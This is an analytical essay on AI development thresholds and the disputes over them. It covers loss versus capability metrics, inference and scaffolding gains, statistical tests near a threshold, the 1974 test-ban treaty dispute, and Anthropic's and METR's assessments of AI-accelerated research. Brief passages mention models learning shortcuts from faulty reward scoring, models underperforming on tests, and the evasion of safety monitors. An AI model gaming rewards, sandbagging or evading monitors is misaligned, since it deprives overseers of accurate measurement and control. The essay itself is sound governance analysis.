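Much therefore depends on whether companies would tighten a weak first rule. Their record with voluntary frameworks is not encouraging, since they replaced the early numerical triggers for re-testing with looser ones. They might be less likely to loosen a perplexity limit that several companies shared, because each would have a reason to watch the others.

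### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, answered on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own loss curve. Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so readers can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights. Kaplan then combined OpenAI's published losses with scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index:

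| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. Much of that difference came from reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses and scored 130, 133 and 140. A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Kaplan concluded that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capability but not an upper one.

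Anthropic has an interest in which rule the industry adopts, and the scores come from its own version of the index. But the losses are OpenAI's, and Ivanov's analysis of other companies' models supports the same conclusion. So does the timing of past progress. In a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist noted that OpenAI's progress on the index roughly doubled in speed around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspected that the later jump came from Anthropic's own move to large-scale reinforcement learning, though others attributed it to AI help with the company's research.

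Kaplan also thought that a company could easily escape the limit, because changes to the training method can worsen the loss without weakening the model. The third objection was that if the limit covered only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring. If the scoring rewards a shortcut, the model learns to take it, and the company has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents.

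A rule that missed post-training would slow progress less than intended. If it also made companies rely more on post-training, the riskier stage, it could leave them with more dangerous models at the same level of capability. Nobody has measured how large that effect would be, and companies already spend heavily on reinforcement learning with no such rule in place. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points to another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

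Training compute also fails to record some capability gains. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kaplan repeated a disclosure by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, fell below the 10^26 FLOP threshold in California and New York law. Better algorithms were enough to advance the frontier below that threshold, and there is no sign that Anthropic kept its models small to avoid it.

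### Gains made outside the model

Perplexity, compute and most benchmark scores describe a model. What people can do with the model also depends on what they connect it to and how long they let it run. Goemans and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, sort such improvements into three groups:

- *Inference gain* comes from spending more computing power when the model runs, for example by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts.
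- *Systems gain* comes from tools and scaffolding, meaning software around the model that gives it instructions, stores its notes or coordinates several copies.
- *Asset gain* comes from things that the developer doesn't have, such as a government's classified data or a list of undisclosed software flaws.

Inference gain is the easiest to calculate. On the invented ladder of hacking exercises, the first rung is at 20% and the halt at 80%. Suppose a model has a 15% chance of solving each exercise per attempt, and the user can tell at once whether an attempt worked. With one attempt, the model scores about 15% and reaches no rung. With ten independent attempts, its chance on each exercise is 1 − 0.85^10, or about 80%, and it reaches the halt. Real models gain less because they tend to fail the same exercises repeatedly. But a developer that tests with one attempt while its customers can pay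 for ten will place the model too low on the ladder.

Goemans and colleagues cite cases in which weaker models caught up in this way. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. With a new way of combining many attempts, a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba matched larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini.

They cite two examples of systems gain. Big Sleep, a Google system that gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, became the first AI agent to find a previously unknown software flaw. In 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built an elaborate scaffold around Anthropic's Claude Code and used it for hacking.

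Building a scaffold costs far less than pretraining a model, and once someone has published the design, anyone can copy it. The people who make these gains often do not work for the developer, and may make them months after release. A halt on training would not stop them. A model that tested below a rung in March could be well above it by September without any change to the model itself.

Most systems built on top of a model add little to what it can already do, and critics might say that the quality of the underlying model still sets the main limit on performance. Goemans and colleagues accept that rules about models remain relevant, but want to add rules for the organisations, cloud providers and AI agents that put models to use. They also say that developers increasingly ask what a person with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, rather than looking for its absolute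 ceiling. That gives a judge something definite to test, such as what a skilled group could do with a month and $100,000. The answer goes out of date as tools improve, so the judge would have to retest models that have already passed.

### Concrete lines and meaningful ones

In August and September 2025, Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers from companies, universities and nonprofits for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but they were split on whether regulators should set red lines. One difficulty they raised was that a line concrete enough to enforce drifts away from the danger it stands for. Almost all of them favoured transparency measures. The 25 were those who accepted out of 182 invited, so they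 may not represent the field.

The difficulty shows up in each of the lines that people have proposed for AI:

| Line | What an inspector has to check | Gains that it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP of training compute | Chip and cloud records | Better algorithms |
| A pretraining loss of 0.70 | The model's predictions on a shared text | Post-training, tools, longer reasoning |
| A score of 150 on a benchmark index | Test results for the finished model | Skills that the benchmarks don't cover; later scaffolding |
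| AI that doubles the speed of AI research | How fast research went, and how fast it would have gone without AI | Very few |

An inspector can check the first line with invoices. To check the last, the inspector needs to know how fast research would have gone without the AI, and two honest inspectors could reach different answers. Anthropic's two statements in November about whether it had met its own threshold for AI research show how much depends on how one interprets such a line.

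Concrete lines also get worse with age. A new line usually matches the danger fairly well, because people choose it by looking at existing models. Developers then find improvements that the metric does not record, partly because the line makes those improvements more attractive. A broad description of the danger does not age this way, but a developer that wants to continue can argue over its wording at any time.

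### Several metrics at once

Kaplan proposed tracking three more things alongside loss: the finished model's capability on something like the Epoch index, its ability to evade safety monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors working inside the companies would check the results, including those for models that outsiders cannot use. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already suggested publishing how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power. Pachocki also wanted "other measurements", so neither side was arguing for a single number.

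Adding metrics closes particular gaps. If a company holds its loss steady but improves its model through reinforcement learning, the improvement will show up on the index. But someone has to decide in advance what happens when the metrics disagree, and Kaplan's figures show how easily they can. If the limits had been a loss of 0.89 and an index score of 145, GPT-4.5 would have crossed only the first and o3 only the second. A rule that triggers the response when either limit is crossed would have stopped both models, while a rule that requires both would have stopped neither.

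If a rule requires every metric to agree, a developer can stay below the trigger by holding back just one. Averaging the metrics is not much better, since a developer can offset a sharp rise in one by keeping another low. Letting any single metric trigger the response removes these options but produces more false alarms. If each of three metrics has an independent 5% chance of wrongly flagging a model, at least one will do so 14% of the time. With ten metrics, the figure is 40%. Developers would not tolerate that many false alarms for long if each one meant a halt.

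The response could depend on how many metrics cross their thresholds. One crossing might require a full assessment by outside testers, which is burdensome but bearable, and two might require a halt. A developer could still avoid the halt by keeping a second metric just below its threshold, but only after outsiders had examined the model closely. A judge could also treat disagreement between metrics as a signal. When the index rises by 22 points and the loss does not change, the gains are coming from somewhere other than pretraining, and the judge can ask the developer where.

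Adding metrics helps only if they miss different things. A loss figure, a benchmark index and a test of research skills might all measure the same model, without tools, in the week before release. None of them would then record any gains from a scaffold that a customer builds after release. Records of how a developer uses its chips, or tests on models already in use, are cruder but would at least fail for different reasons.

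Each extra metric also gives developers another number to contest. If a company's index score has crossed the threshold but its loss has not, the company can argue that the index is wrong, and sometimes the company will be right.

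## Disputing the measurement close to the line

Contesting a result is often the easiest way to stay below a trigger. The developer already has the capability and only has to keep the judge from concluding that the model crossed the rung. It may not have to lie, because every capability test has some error, and near a rung that error is often larger than the model's distance from it.

### One model, three verdicts

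Suppose a rung is set at 50 on some test and a model's true level is 52. The test has a standard error of 4, so if testers measured the model many times, about two-thirds of the scores would fall between 48 and 56, but the judge sees only one score.

The simplest rule is a plain reading, which triggers the response if the score is above 50. A rule-in test triggers it only if the score shows a crossing. At 95% confidence, the score must be more than 1.645 standard errors above the line, which here means above 56.6. A rule-out test triggers the response unless the score excludes a crossing, so at the same confidence any score above 43.4 is enough.

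| True level | Rule-in test fires | Plain reading fires | Rule-out test fires | Rule-in and rule-out disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | under 0.1% | 1% | 20% | 20% |
| 45 | 0.2% | 11% | 65% | 65% |
| 52 | 13% | 69% | 98% | 86% |
| 60 | 80% | 99% | over 99% | 20% |
| 65 | 98% | over 99% | over 99% | 2% |

The rule-in test misses the model at 52 about seven times in eight. The rule-out test almost always catches it, but also flags a model that is truly at 45 about two times in three.

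The last column shows why disputes are concentrated near the line. When a score falls between 43.4 and 56.6, the developer can truthfully say that nobody has shown a crossing, and a critic can truthfully say that nobody has ruled one out. This happens in 86% of tests for a model at 52 but only 2% for a model at 65, where an objection from the developer would be hard to take seriously. A developer that stops just short of a rung therefore puts its model where a dispute is most likely.

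Which test to use depends on which mistake is worse. If the judge starts with no opinion about the model's true level, the rule-in test halts development only when the chance of a crossing exceeds 95%. That makes sense if a needless halt is 19 times as bad as a missed crossing, and the rule-out test makes sense if the reverse is true. People can argue about confidence intervals without noticing that they disagree about this ratio.

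Better measurement narrows the band. If testers quadruple the number of independent test items, the standard error halves to 2. The rule-in test then catches the model at 52 about 26% of the time, and the rule-out test fires on the model at 45 only 20% of the time. But more testing can also help the developer. Suppose it can demand a retest whenever a plain reading goes against it, and the response follows only if every test agrees. At the original standard error of 4, the chance of catching the model at 52 falls from 69% with one test to 48% with two and 33% with three. Averaging the three scores would catch it 81% of the time. Models may also underperform on tests, and retesting does not remove an error that always runs in the same direction.

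OpenAI effectively applied a rule-out test to Astra in August 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability. It then ran harder tests and confirmed 25 days later that Astra had reached that level. A rule-out test works well if it leads quickly to a better measurement, as it did there. Otherwise, the developer remains under suspicion with no way to dispel it.

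### 150 kilotons

The United States and the Soviet Union spent more than a decade in a dispute of this kind. In July 1974 they signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which from the end of March 1976 limited underground nuclear weapon tests to 150 kilotons, the explosive power of 150,000 tons of TNT. Neither ratified the treaty until 1990, but both said they would respect the limit in the meantime.

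Neither side had instruments at the other's test site, so each relied on distant seismometers. Analysts need a formula to turn the magnitude of a shock into yield, and the right formula depends on the rock. The hot rock deep under the American test site in Nevada absorbs more of a shock than the older, colder rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan. The same bomb therefore produces a larger reading in Kazakhstan, and a formula fitted to American tests overstates Soviet yields.

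Suppose that magnitude rises by 0.8 for every tenfold increase in yield, and that the Kazakh rock adds 0.35 to every reading. Without a correction, a Soviet test of 100 kilotons looks like one of about 270. If analysts correct for the rock but subtract only 0.2, the same test looks like 154 kilotons, just over the limit, so a modest disagreement about geology can make a legal test look like a violation.

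From 1984 the Reagan administration reported to Congress that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the yield limit, while acknowledging that the evidence was ambiguous. Many seismologists replied that, with the right correction, the readings were consistent with the limit. In 1986 the CIA changed its method, which lowered its estimates of Soviet yields, but the administration kept the charge.

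Each side already had data that might have settled the argument. Under a protocol to the treaty, they were to exchange details of their test sites' geology and the yields of some past explosions, which would have let each side calibrate its formula. But the exchange would begin only after ratification, and the Reagan administration did not want to ratify without better verification.

The negotiators knew that bomb designers cannot predict a yield exactly, so the two governments agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. Either side could ask for consultations about them. This kept an honest accident from wrecking the treaty, but nobody had defined "slight", so it was unclear which breaches were excused. The agreement also did nothing about errors in measuring the other side's tests, which turned out to be the main problem.

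In August 1988 American and Soviet teams attended a nuclear test in Nevada, and that September they attended another in Kazakhstan. Each side could measure both explosions with a cable in a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and the yield can be calculated from how fast the cable shortens. Both sides could check their seismic formulas against these independent measurements. A new protocol in 1990 gave each country the right to take such measurements at the other's larger tests. The treaty entered into force that December, about seven weeks after the last Soviet nuclear test.

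AI developers and their judges have the same two problems. Their readings are noisy, and they disagree about how to convert a reading into the quantity that the rule limits. Taking more readings helps with the noise, but resolving the disagreement requires evidence from inside the other party's site.

### A line drawn at double speed

The nearest AI equivalent is the argument over one of Anthropic's own thresholds, which concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic considers the threshold met in either of two cases. One is that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The other, which caused the dispute, is a "dramatic acceleration" in the pace of AI progress, and it has several conditions:

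- Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research.
- The rate is also double the fastest that Anthropic has observed over at least three model generations without such contributions.
- It is plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more chips.
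- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, which is the 81-fold yearly growth of Anthropic's illustration.

Crossing this line does not trigger a halt. Anthropic plans ambitious security research, records of all critical AI development work, systematic checks of its models' alignment, and risk reports with outside review. The company therefore had less reason to dispute a measurement than it would on the top rung of a halt ladder.

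Analysts estimate the pace of progress by scoring models on an index, fitting one trend to older models and another to recent ones, and dividing the second slope by the first. To apply the policy, they must also estimate how fast the company would have moved without AI, and the result can depend heavily on that estimate. Suppose progress is running at twice its old pace and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, the pace would have been 1.2 times the old one, and 2 divided by 1.2 is only 1.67. The pace has therefore doubled compared with the past, but not compared with what it would be now without AI. On these assumptions, the pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the old one to pass both comparisons.

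### "Less than a factor of 2"

Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 risk report that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". It was fairly confident that something other than AI had caused the 2025 speedup, but believed its models had become a key reason the faster pace was continuing. It said it was less sure than in earlier reports. According to Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company explained that its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered gains in capability.

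*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2 in the private version that METR read. Anthropic thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that it seemed "plausible" that the true factor exceeded 2 overall. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures for one indicator, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

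Anthropic's public statement was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2. But 1.3 would have fit the statement just as well, so readers had no reason to think the threshold was close. The statement also left out the company's own doubt about whether it had crossed the threshold.

METR's reviewers thought it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by 15 July, but Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not. These views are compatible, since someone who puts the chance of a crossing at 30% will lean against it and still call it plausible. At that estimate, a plain reading would leave the threshold unmet, but a test that requires ruling out a crossing with 95% confidence would be triggered.

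METR published its own measurements on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), alongside its review of the risk report. A small team had spent eleven weeks working with Anthropic's internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. METR thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, the estimate was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

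The three rules give different results for that interval. A rule-in test does not fire, because the interval's lower end, 1.5, is below 2. A plain reading of 1.9 does not fire either, though it is close. A rule-out test fires, because the interval extends well past 2. Anthropic's policy does not specify which rule applies. It requires only a plausible link to establish AI's role, and it gives no standard of proof for the doubling itself.

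METR's conversion was also open to dispute, as the seismologists' had been. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from every developer lowered the estimate to 1.4. To explain that gap, METR suggested that Anthropic's early scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

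The estimate also depends on which models are included. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) traces the rise in published estimates from at least 1.5 in one system card to about 1.7 in another and then to METR's 1.9. Some of the last increase came from adding models that Anthropic had never released. Mowshowitz grants that someone looking only at public models could have argued that progress had jumped once and then continued at its normal rate. The public did not have enough information to settle the question.

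### The prospectus and the system card

While METR was finishing its work, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and had to describe its risks to investors. Its statements changed quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Document | What Anthropic told readers |
|---|---|---|
| August | Risk report | Research is faster, by a factor below 2 |
| 26 October | Prospectus | It might not identify a significant acceleration until after the event |
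| 2 November | First amendment | It had already missed one in the past, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | System card for Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment | It has met the threshold, judging by expected models and its overall rate of progress |

The last version also dropped Anthropic's statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Investors who read the amended filing learned about the change first. Zinner, who compared the three versions, found no separate announcement of it in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

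The apparent contradiction between 9 and 10 November comes from the policy's words "observe or expect". Anthropic says it relies on expectation because much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators". By the time a benchmark trend shows a faster pace, the research behind it is months old. A company that waited for proof would always declare the crossing late, so relying on forecasts is more cautious. Anthropic also declared a threshold met when the latest model's results would have allowed it to wait, which is the opposite of what a developer disputing a measurement would do.

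Critics can still object to the order of events. Seventeen weeks passed between 15 July, the date of the models under review, and the determination on 10 November. At the doubled pace in Anthropic's illustration, effective compute would have grown about fourfold in that time, enough to require a new round of tests under the company's first policy. The forecasts behind the determination are also private. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it could not publish, and Anthropic did not tell investors which models it had in mind or when it expected them.

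Some outsiders thought the company was still being slow. Cotra (2026) concluded on 6 November, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, and had not seen the unredacted report. The conclusion rests on comparing today's pace with the past pace, and would be weaker under the policy's other comparison, with the pace Anthropic would expect today without AI.

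The venue may also have had some influence. American securities law makes a company liable to investors for misleading statements in a prospectus, which gives its lawyers a strong reason to disclose a threshold the company may be about to meet. Readers of a voluntary risk report have much weaker protection.

### Rewording a rung as a model approaches

Anthropic changed the wording of this threshold several times while its models were getting closer to it:

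| Version | When the threshold for AI research was met |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, or effective compute grew as much in one year as in two average years between 2018 and 2024 |
| March 2025 | The same two conditions, now as separate levels |
| February 2026 | No entry-level condition; AI could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
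| April 2026 | The same, but "progress" explicitly meant overall capabilities, not researchers' productivity |
| July 2026 | Models could replace all the research staff, or the pace was double both baselines, partly because of AI |

Rules like these need revising because the people who wrote the first version were guessing about systems that did not yet exist. But a company that can rewrite a rung whenever a model gets near it will never have to climb one. Each change needs to be judged separately, and the judgments differ.

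The April change looks like a correction. Anthropic explained that readers had pointed out an ambiguity, and that the new text did not significantly change the policy. The two readings nevertheless differed greatly. In Anthropic's illustration, half of each year's growth comes from compute and half from better algorithms. Cotra assumes that finding better algorithms depends equally on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments, so doubling the researchers' productivity speeds up discovery by the square root of 2, or 1.4 times. Compute grows as before, so the overall pace rises by only about 20%. To double the overall pace, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast, which takes nine times the labour. Cotra's own estimate is four to nine times, and perhaps ten by now, because ideas get harder to find.

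If Anthropic had meant productivity, its models might have met the threshold by the summer. Kwa (2026), another METR researcher, estimated that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers in the second quarter. Kwa started from the company's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the estimate.

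So the clarification ruled out the interpretation that models would have met first. But the older text supports Anthropic. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes the October 2024 version, which counted growth in the "effective training compute of the world's most capable model". That measures overall progress, and nobody could have read it as a statement about productivity.

The effect of the changed baseline is harder to judge. Anthropic originally estimated that effective compute grew about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, so two years' growth in one meant roughly a thousandfold increase. In the current policy's illustration, an 81-fold increase is enough. If the two figures measure the same thing, the new threshold is much easier to cross. But using the fastest extended period as the baseline, instead of an average, makes it harder to cross. If normal growth is ninefold a year but the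 fastest period was 15-fold, the threshold is 225-fold instead of 81-fold. Crossing it now also depends on the cause of the acceleration and whether it will continue, and a developer can dispute each of these conditions.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 did not meet the entry-level condition, but that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and needed more subjective judgement than the company would have liked. The rewrite that removed the condition took effect two weeks later. Anthropic now asks instead whether models could replace its entire research staff, which is a much higher bar.

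In Anthropic's favour, the rewrite had been planned for about a year, so Opus 4.6 did not cause it. The old policy required Anthropic to make a written case about the risk of misaligned behaviour once a model met the condition. The company published a sabotage risk report anyway, and its new policy has a separate category for that risk. But the public lost the lower rung, which would have given an earlier warning, just as models were about to reach it. GovAI also reacted rather negatively to the rewrite at first, though it noted that Anthropic was not lowering any existing protection.

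The most troubling change concerns a different threshold, for help with new chemical and biological weapons. In its February risk report, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet give uplift to well-resourced groups. In May it revised the threshold. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the old wording covered AI that could "significantly help" such groups, and the new wording covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. In August, Anthropic reported that its models did not meet the new threshold but might now provide significant uplift, so they might well have met the old one.

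Anthropic said it revised the threshold to track the danger better. The revision may do that, if the main obstacle to a new weapon is finding a few hundred specialists who are hard to hire even with plenty of money. But the same reason applied a year earlier, when no model was close to the threshold and the company would have lost nothing by changing it. A company can have good reasons to change a threshold, but it should not apply the new one to a model that is already close to the old one.

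As a safeguard, a developer that rewords a rung could keep applying the old text to every model already in training and publish both results. If the results match, the rewording had no effect on how the model was classified, and there is little reason for suspicion. If they differ, the developer has to explain why the old line was wrong, and everybody can see what the change allowed. Under this rule, the developer would have stated publicly in August that a model was over one version of the weapons threshold and under the other.

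### Who decides

Anthropic was a party to all these disputes and also decided them. Self-certification has advantages, since the company's staff know more about their models than any outsider does and can reach a decision in days. But a company that benefits from low readings in borderline cases will tend to scrutinize the high ones more closely. This can happen without dishonesty, because people seldom look for mistakes in results they like.

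In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's February finding that the risk from automated research was very low. It thought the evidence was inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small, coarsely worded staff survey, and its summary had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. The outside review improved the reasoning without changing the verdict, but the same mistakes could have determined the verdict for a model closer to the line.

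The terms of a review matter as much as the reviewer. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under an agreement that allowed Anthropic to redact the review or veto its publication. Anthropic did neither and asked only for small changes that did not change the conclusions. The terms for the November assessment were better because METR could also disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material.

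METR reported that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but not most of what supported them. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other developers. That is a serious reason, especially for advocates of a halt, because publishing a leading company's training methods would speed up everyone else. But it also lets the company being examined decide what the public may see, so readers who doubt METR's conclusions can't check most of the evidence behind them.

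METR's access was also incomplete. It worked from records and interviews, and it did not ask to try Anthropic's unreleased models and was not offered the chance. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR took no payment, but it needs companies' goodwill to be invited back, and a future evaluator under commercial pressure might soften a borderline finding to keep its access. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers METR's central finding significant despite these limits. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as necessary for getting a report at all. He also endorses journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the full version.

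A regulator with a right to see the evidence could avoid most of these problems. States already let nuclear inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency see commercially and militarily sensitive material, and the agency reports whether it found a breach while keeping the details confidential. For AI, a second technical team with the same access could check the first team's analysis in private. An official, rather than the developer, could then decide which passages are too sensitive to publish.

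Anthropic's policy similarly recommends that third parties decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems, and whether each case is good enough. The company's own oversight trust gained the power in April to request an outside review of a risk report, but had not used it when The Next Web covered the August report.

Independent judges will still disagree about models near a line. Researchers at METR disagreed among themselves over how much AI had sped up Anthropic's researchers, and Cotra read the policy differently from most of those who had seen the private data in the summer. Suppose five experts put the chance that a model has crossed the line at 20%, 30%, 30%, 40% and 60%. The panel would clear the model by four to one on a majority vote, but could not clear it under a rule-out test, because even the least worried expert sees a 20% chance that it has crossed.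 Whoever sets up such a panel should therefore fix the standard of proof before the first case, while no developer knows which side of the line its next model will be on.

The standard could also vary with the response. A judge might require outside testing whenever a crossing cannot be ruled out, and a halt whenever a plain reading is over the line. On the test in the first table, a model at 52 would then face outside testing 98% of the time and a halt 69% of the time. A model at 45 would face outside testing 65% of the time and a mistaken halt 11% of the time. The testers' findings would also give the judge a second measurement, which would shorten later disputes about the first.

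## When staying below the line is what the line is for

A developer whose model scores 79% on a ladder that halts development at 80% can defend itself by saying it kept the rule. The people who drew the line were marking where risk becomes unacceptable, so they must have thought the risk below it acceptable. If several developers stop just short, each has given up a stronger model it would otherwise have built, and the cluster of scores below the line is good evidence that the rule works. Similarly, when a city limits buildings to 30 metres and many are built to that height, nobody accuses the architects of evasion.

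Fairness supports the same conclusion, because companies need to know in advance what they may not do. An official who treats 79% as suspicious is enforcing a lower, unwritten line, and developers who learn of it will stay just below that one instead. If 79% is too dangerous, the people who set the line should lower it.

This defence is convincing when the score measures the danger itself, experts know where the danger begins, the line exists to prohibit something, and the harms from separate models do not accumulate. Each of these conditions can fail on a trigger ladder.

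Scores and compute counts are proxy metrics, so a cluster of models below the line shows only that developers kept a number down. A developer that stops training at 79% has a weaker model than it could have had, but one that pursues gains the test misses can stay below the line without holding its model back. Nvidia did something similar with the chips it built to fit export limits.

Where the danger begins is also a guess. On the invented ladder, experts put it at around 90%. The chance that it begins below 79% is about 1% if their uncertainty has a standard deviation of 5 points, and about 14% if the standard deviation is 10 points. Crowding also makes test errors matter more. Suppose twelve developers each stop at a measured 79%, on a test with a standard error of 4 points. Some of those scores will be too low, and the strongest of the twelve models will on average have a true level of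 about 85%, which removes about half of a buffer that looked ample for one model near the line.

Lower rungs often serve as early warnings. A developer that reaches 20% only has to inform the judge, so that somebody outside the company starts looking. The threshold doesn't mark the point where a model becomes unacceptable. If a developer keeps its score at 19% while its models improve in ways the test doesn't record, it follows the rule, but the judge doesn't get the early warning the designers intended.

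A risk that is acceptable once may not be acceptable when repeated. Suppose experts tolerate a 1% yearly chance of disaster from a model just below the line. If twelve developers each keep one such model in use for five years, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is about 45%.

So the defence works well for a developer that stopped short and has a weaker model as a result, as long as the buffer is wide. It works much less well for a developer that splits its gains, shifts them out of the metric or disputes the result.

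### Small releases and large jumps

A developer accused of splitting can go further and argue that small, frequent releases are the safest way to build AI. The best-known version of this argument is in OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company once expected artificial general intelligence to arrive in a single leap, and in 2019 it held back GPT-2 out of caution. It now expects a series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last, and thinks developers make the next one safe by learning from the current one, an approach it calls iterative deployment. A commenter on *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* quotes the company describing steady gains as "an advantage for safety" because the world can adapt to them and report problems.

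Suppose danger begins at an unknown point on a scale from 0 to 100. A developer that climbs 5 points at a time and stops at the first sign of danger overshoots by 2.5 points on average, while one that climbs 50 points at a time overshoots by 25.

In July 2026, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), staff trying out a model built for long tasks saw failures that its existing tests had missed. Few people had the model at that point. The company paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access.

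But the overshoot stays small only if somebody notices the danger and stops. A developer that releases a series of models without a stopping rule never learns when to end it. Fortune (2025) reported a related objection from Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI. He thought the company's argument tipped it towards releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Requiring that evidence before stopping is a rule-in test with a very high bar.

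In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI had already written that it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and harms shifted. The limits that Altman and Brockman proposed in November 2026 would add a stopping rule to iterative deployment.

Another reply is that capability can rise smoothly while danger arrives quickly. Suppose an attack takes 50 steps in a row, one mistake ruins it, and each release halves the chance of a mistake:

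| Release | Success on a single step | Success on the whole attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | under 0.1% |
| 2 | 92% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 96% | 13% |
| 4 | 98% | 36% |
| 5 | 99% | 61% |
| 6 | 99.5% | 78% |

Between the second release and the fifth, the score on single steps rises by only 7 points, while the attack goes from almost always failing to usually working. At one release every seven weeks, that takes about five months. Real AI agents can recover from some mistakes, so their curve would look different. But chess programs followed a similar path. They improved fairly steadily for decades, yet went from usually losing to grandmasters to nearly always beating them in little more than ten years.

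People who had used the second release would have learned almost nothing about the fifth, which is a reason to test the whole attack at every step. It is a poor argument for large jumps, because a developer that went straight from the first release to the sixth would give the judge no chance to anticipate the change.

### One more grain

Careful people can approve every release in such a series in good faith. Philosophers have studied this kind of reasoning since the fourth century BC, when Eubulides is thought to have devised the paradox of the heap, or sorites. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), one grain of wheat does not make a heap. If one grain does not, then two do not, and if two do not, then three do not. Repeating this step enough times leads to the absurd conclusion that a million grains do not make a heap.

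Most philosophers think that some step in the argument fails, and they disagree about how. On the epistemic theory, a heap begins at an exact number of grains, but nobody can find out what it is. Others think that no fact settles the matter in a range of borderline cases. On either view, "one more grain makes no difference" cannot be true at every step, even though nobody can point to the grain where it fails.

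A regulator can pick a number without solving the paradox, as legislators do when they set the voting age at 18 even though people mature gradually. A developer at 80% may object that one percentage point cannot turn a safe model into a dangerous one. That is probably true, but the developer could make the same objection at 81% and 82%, and a judge who accepted it once would have no reason to reject it later.

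### The self-torturer

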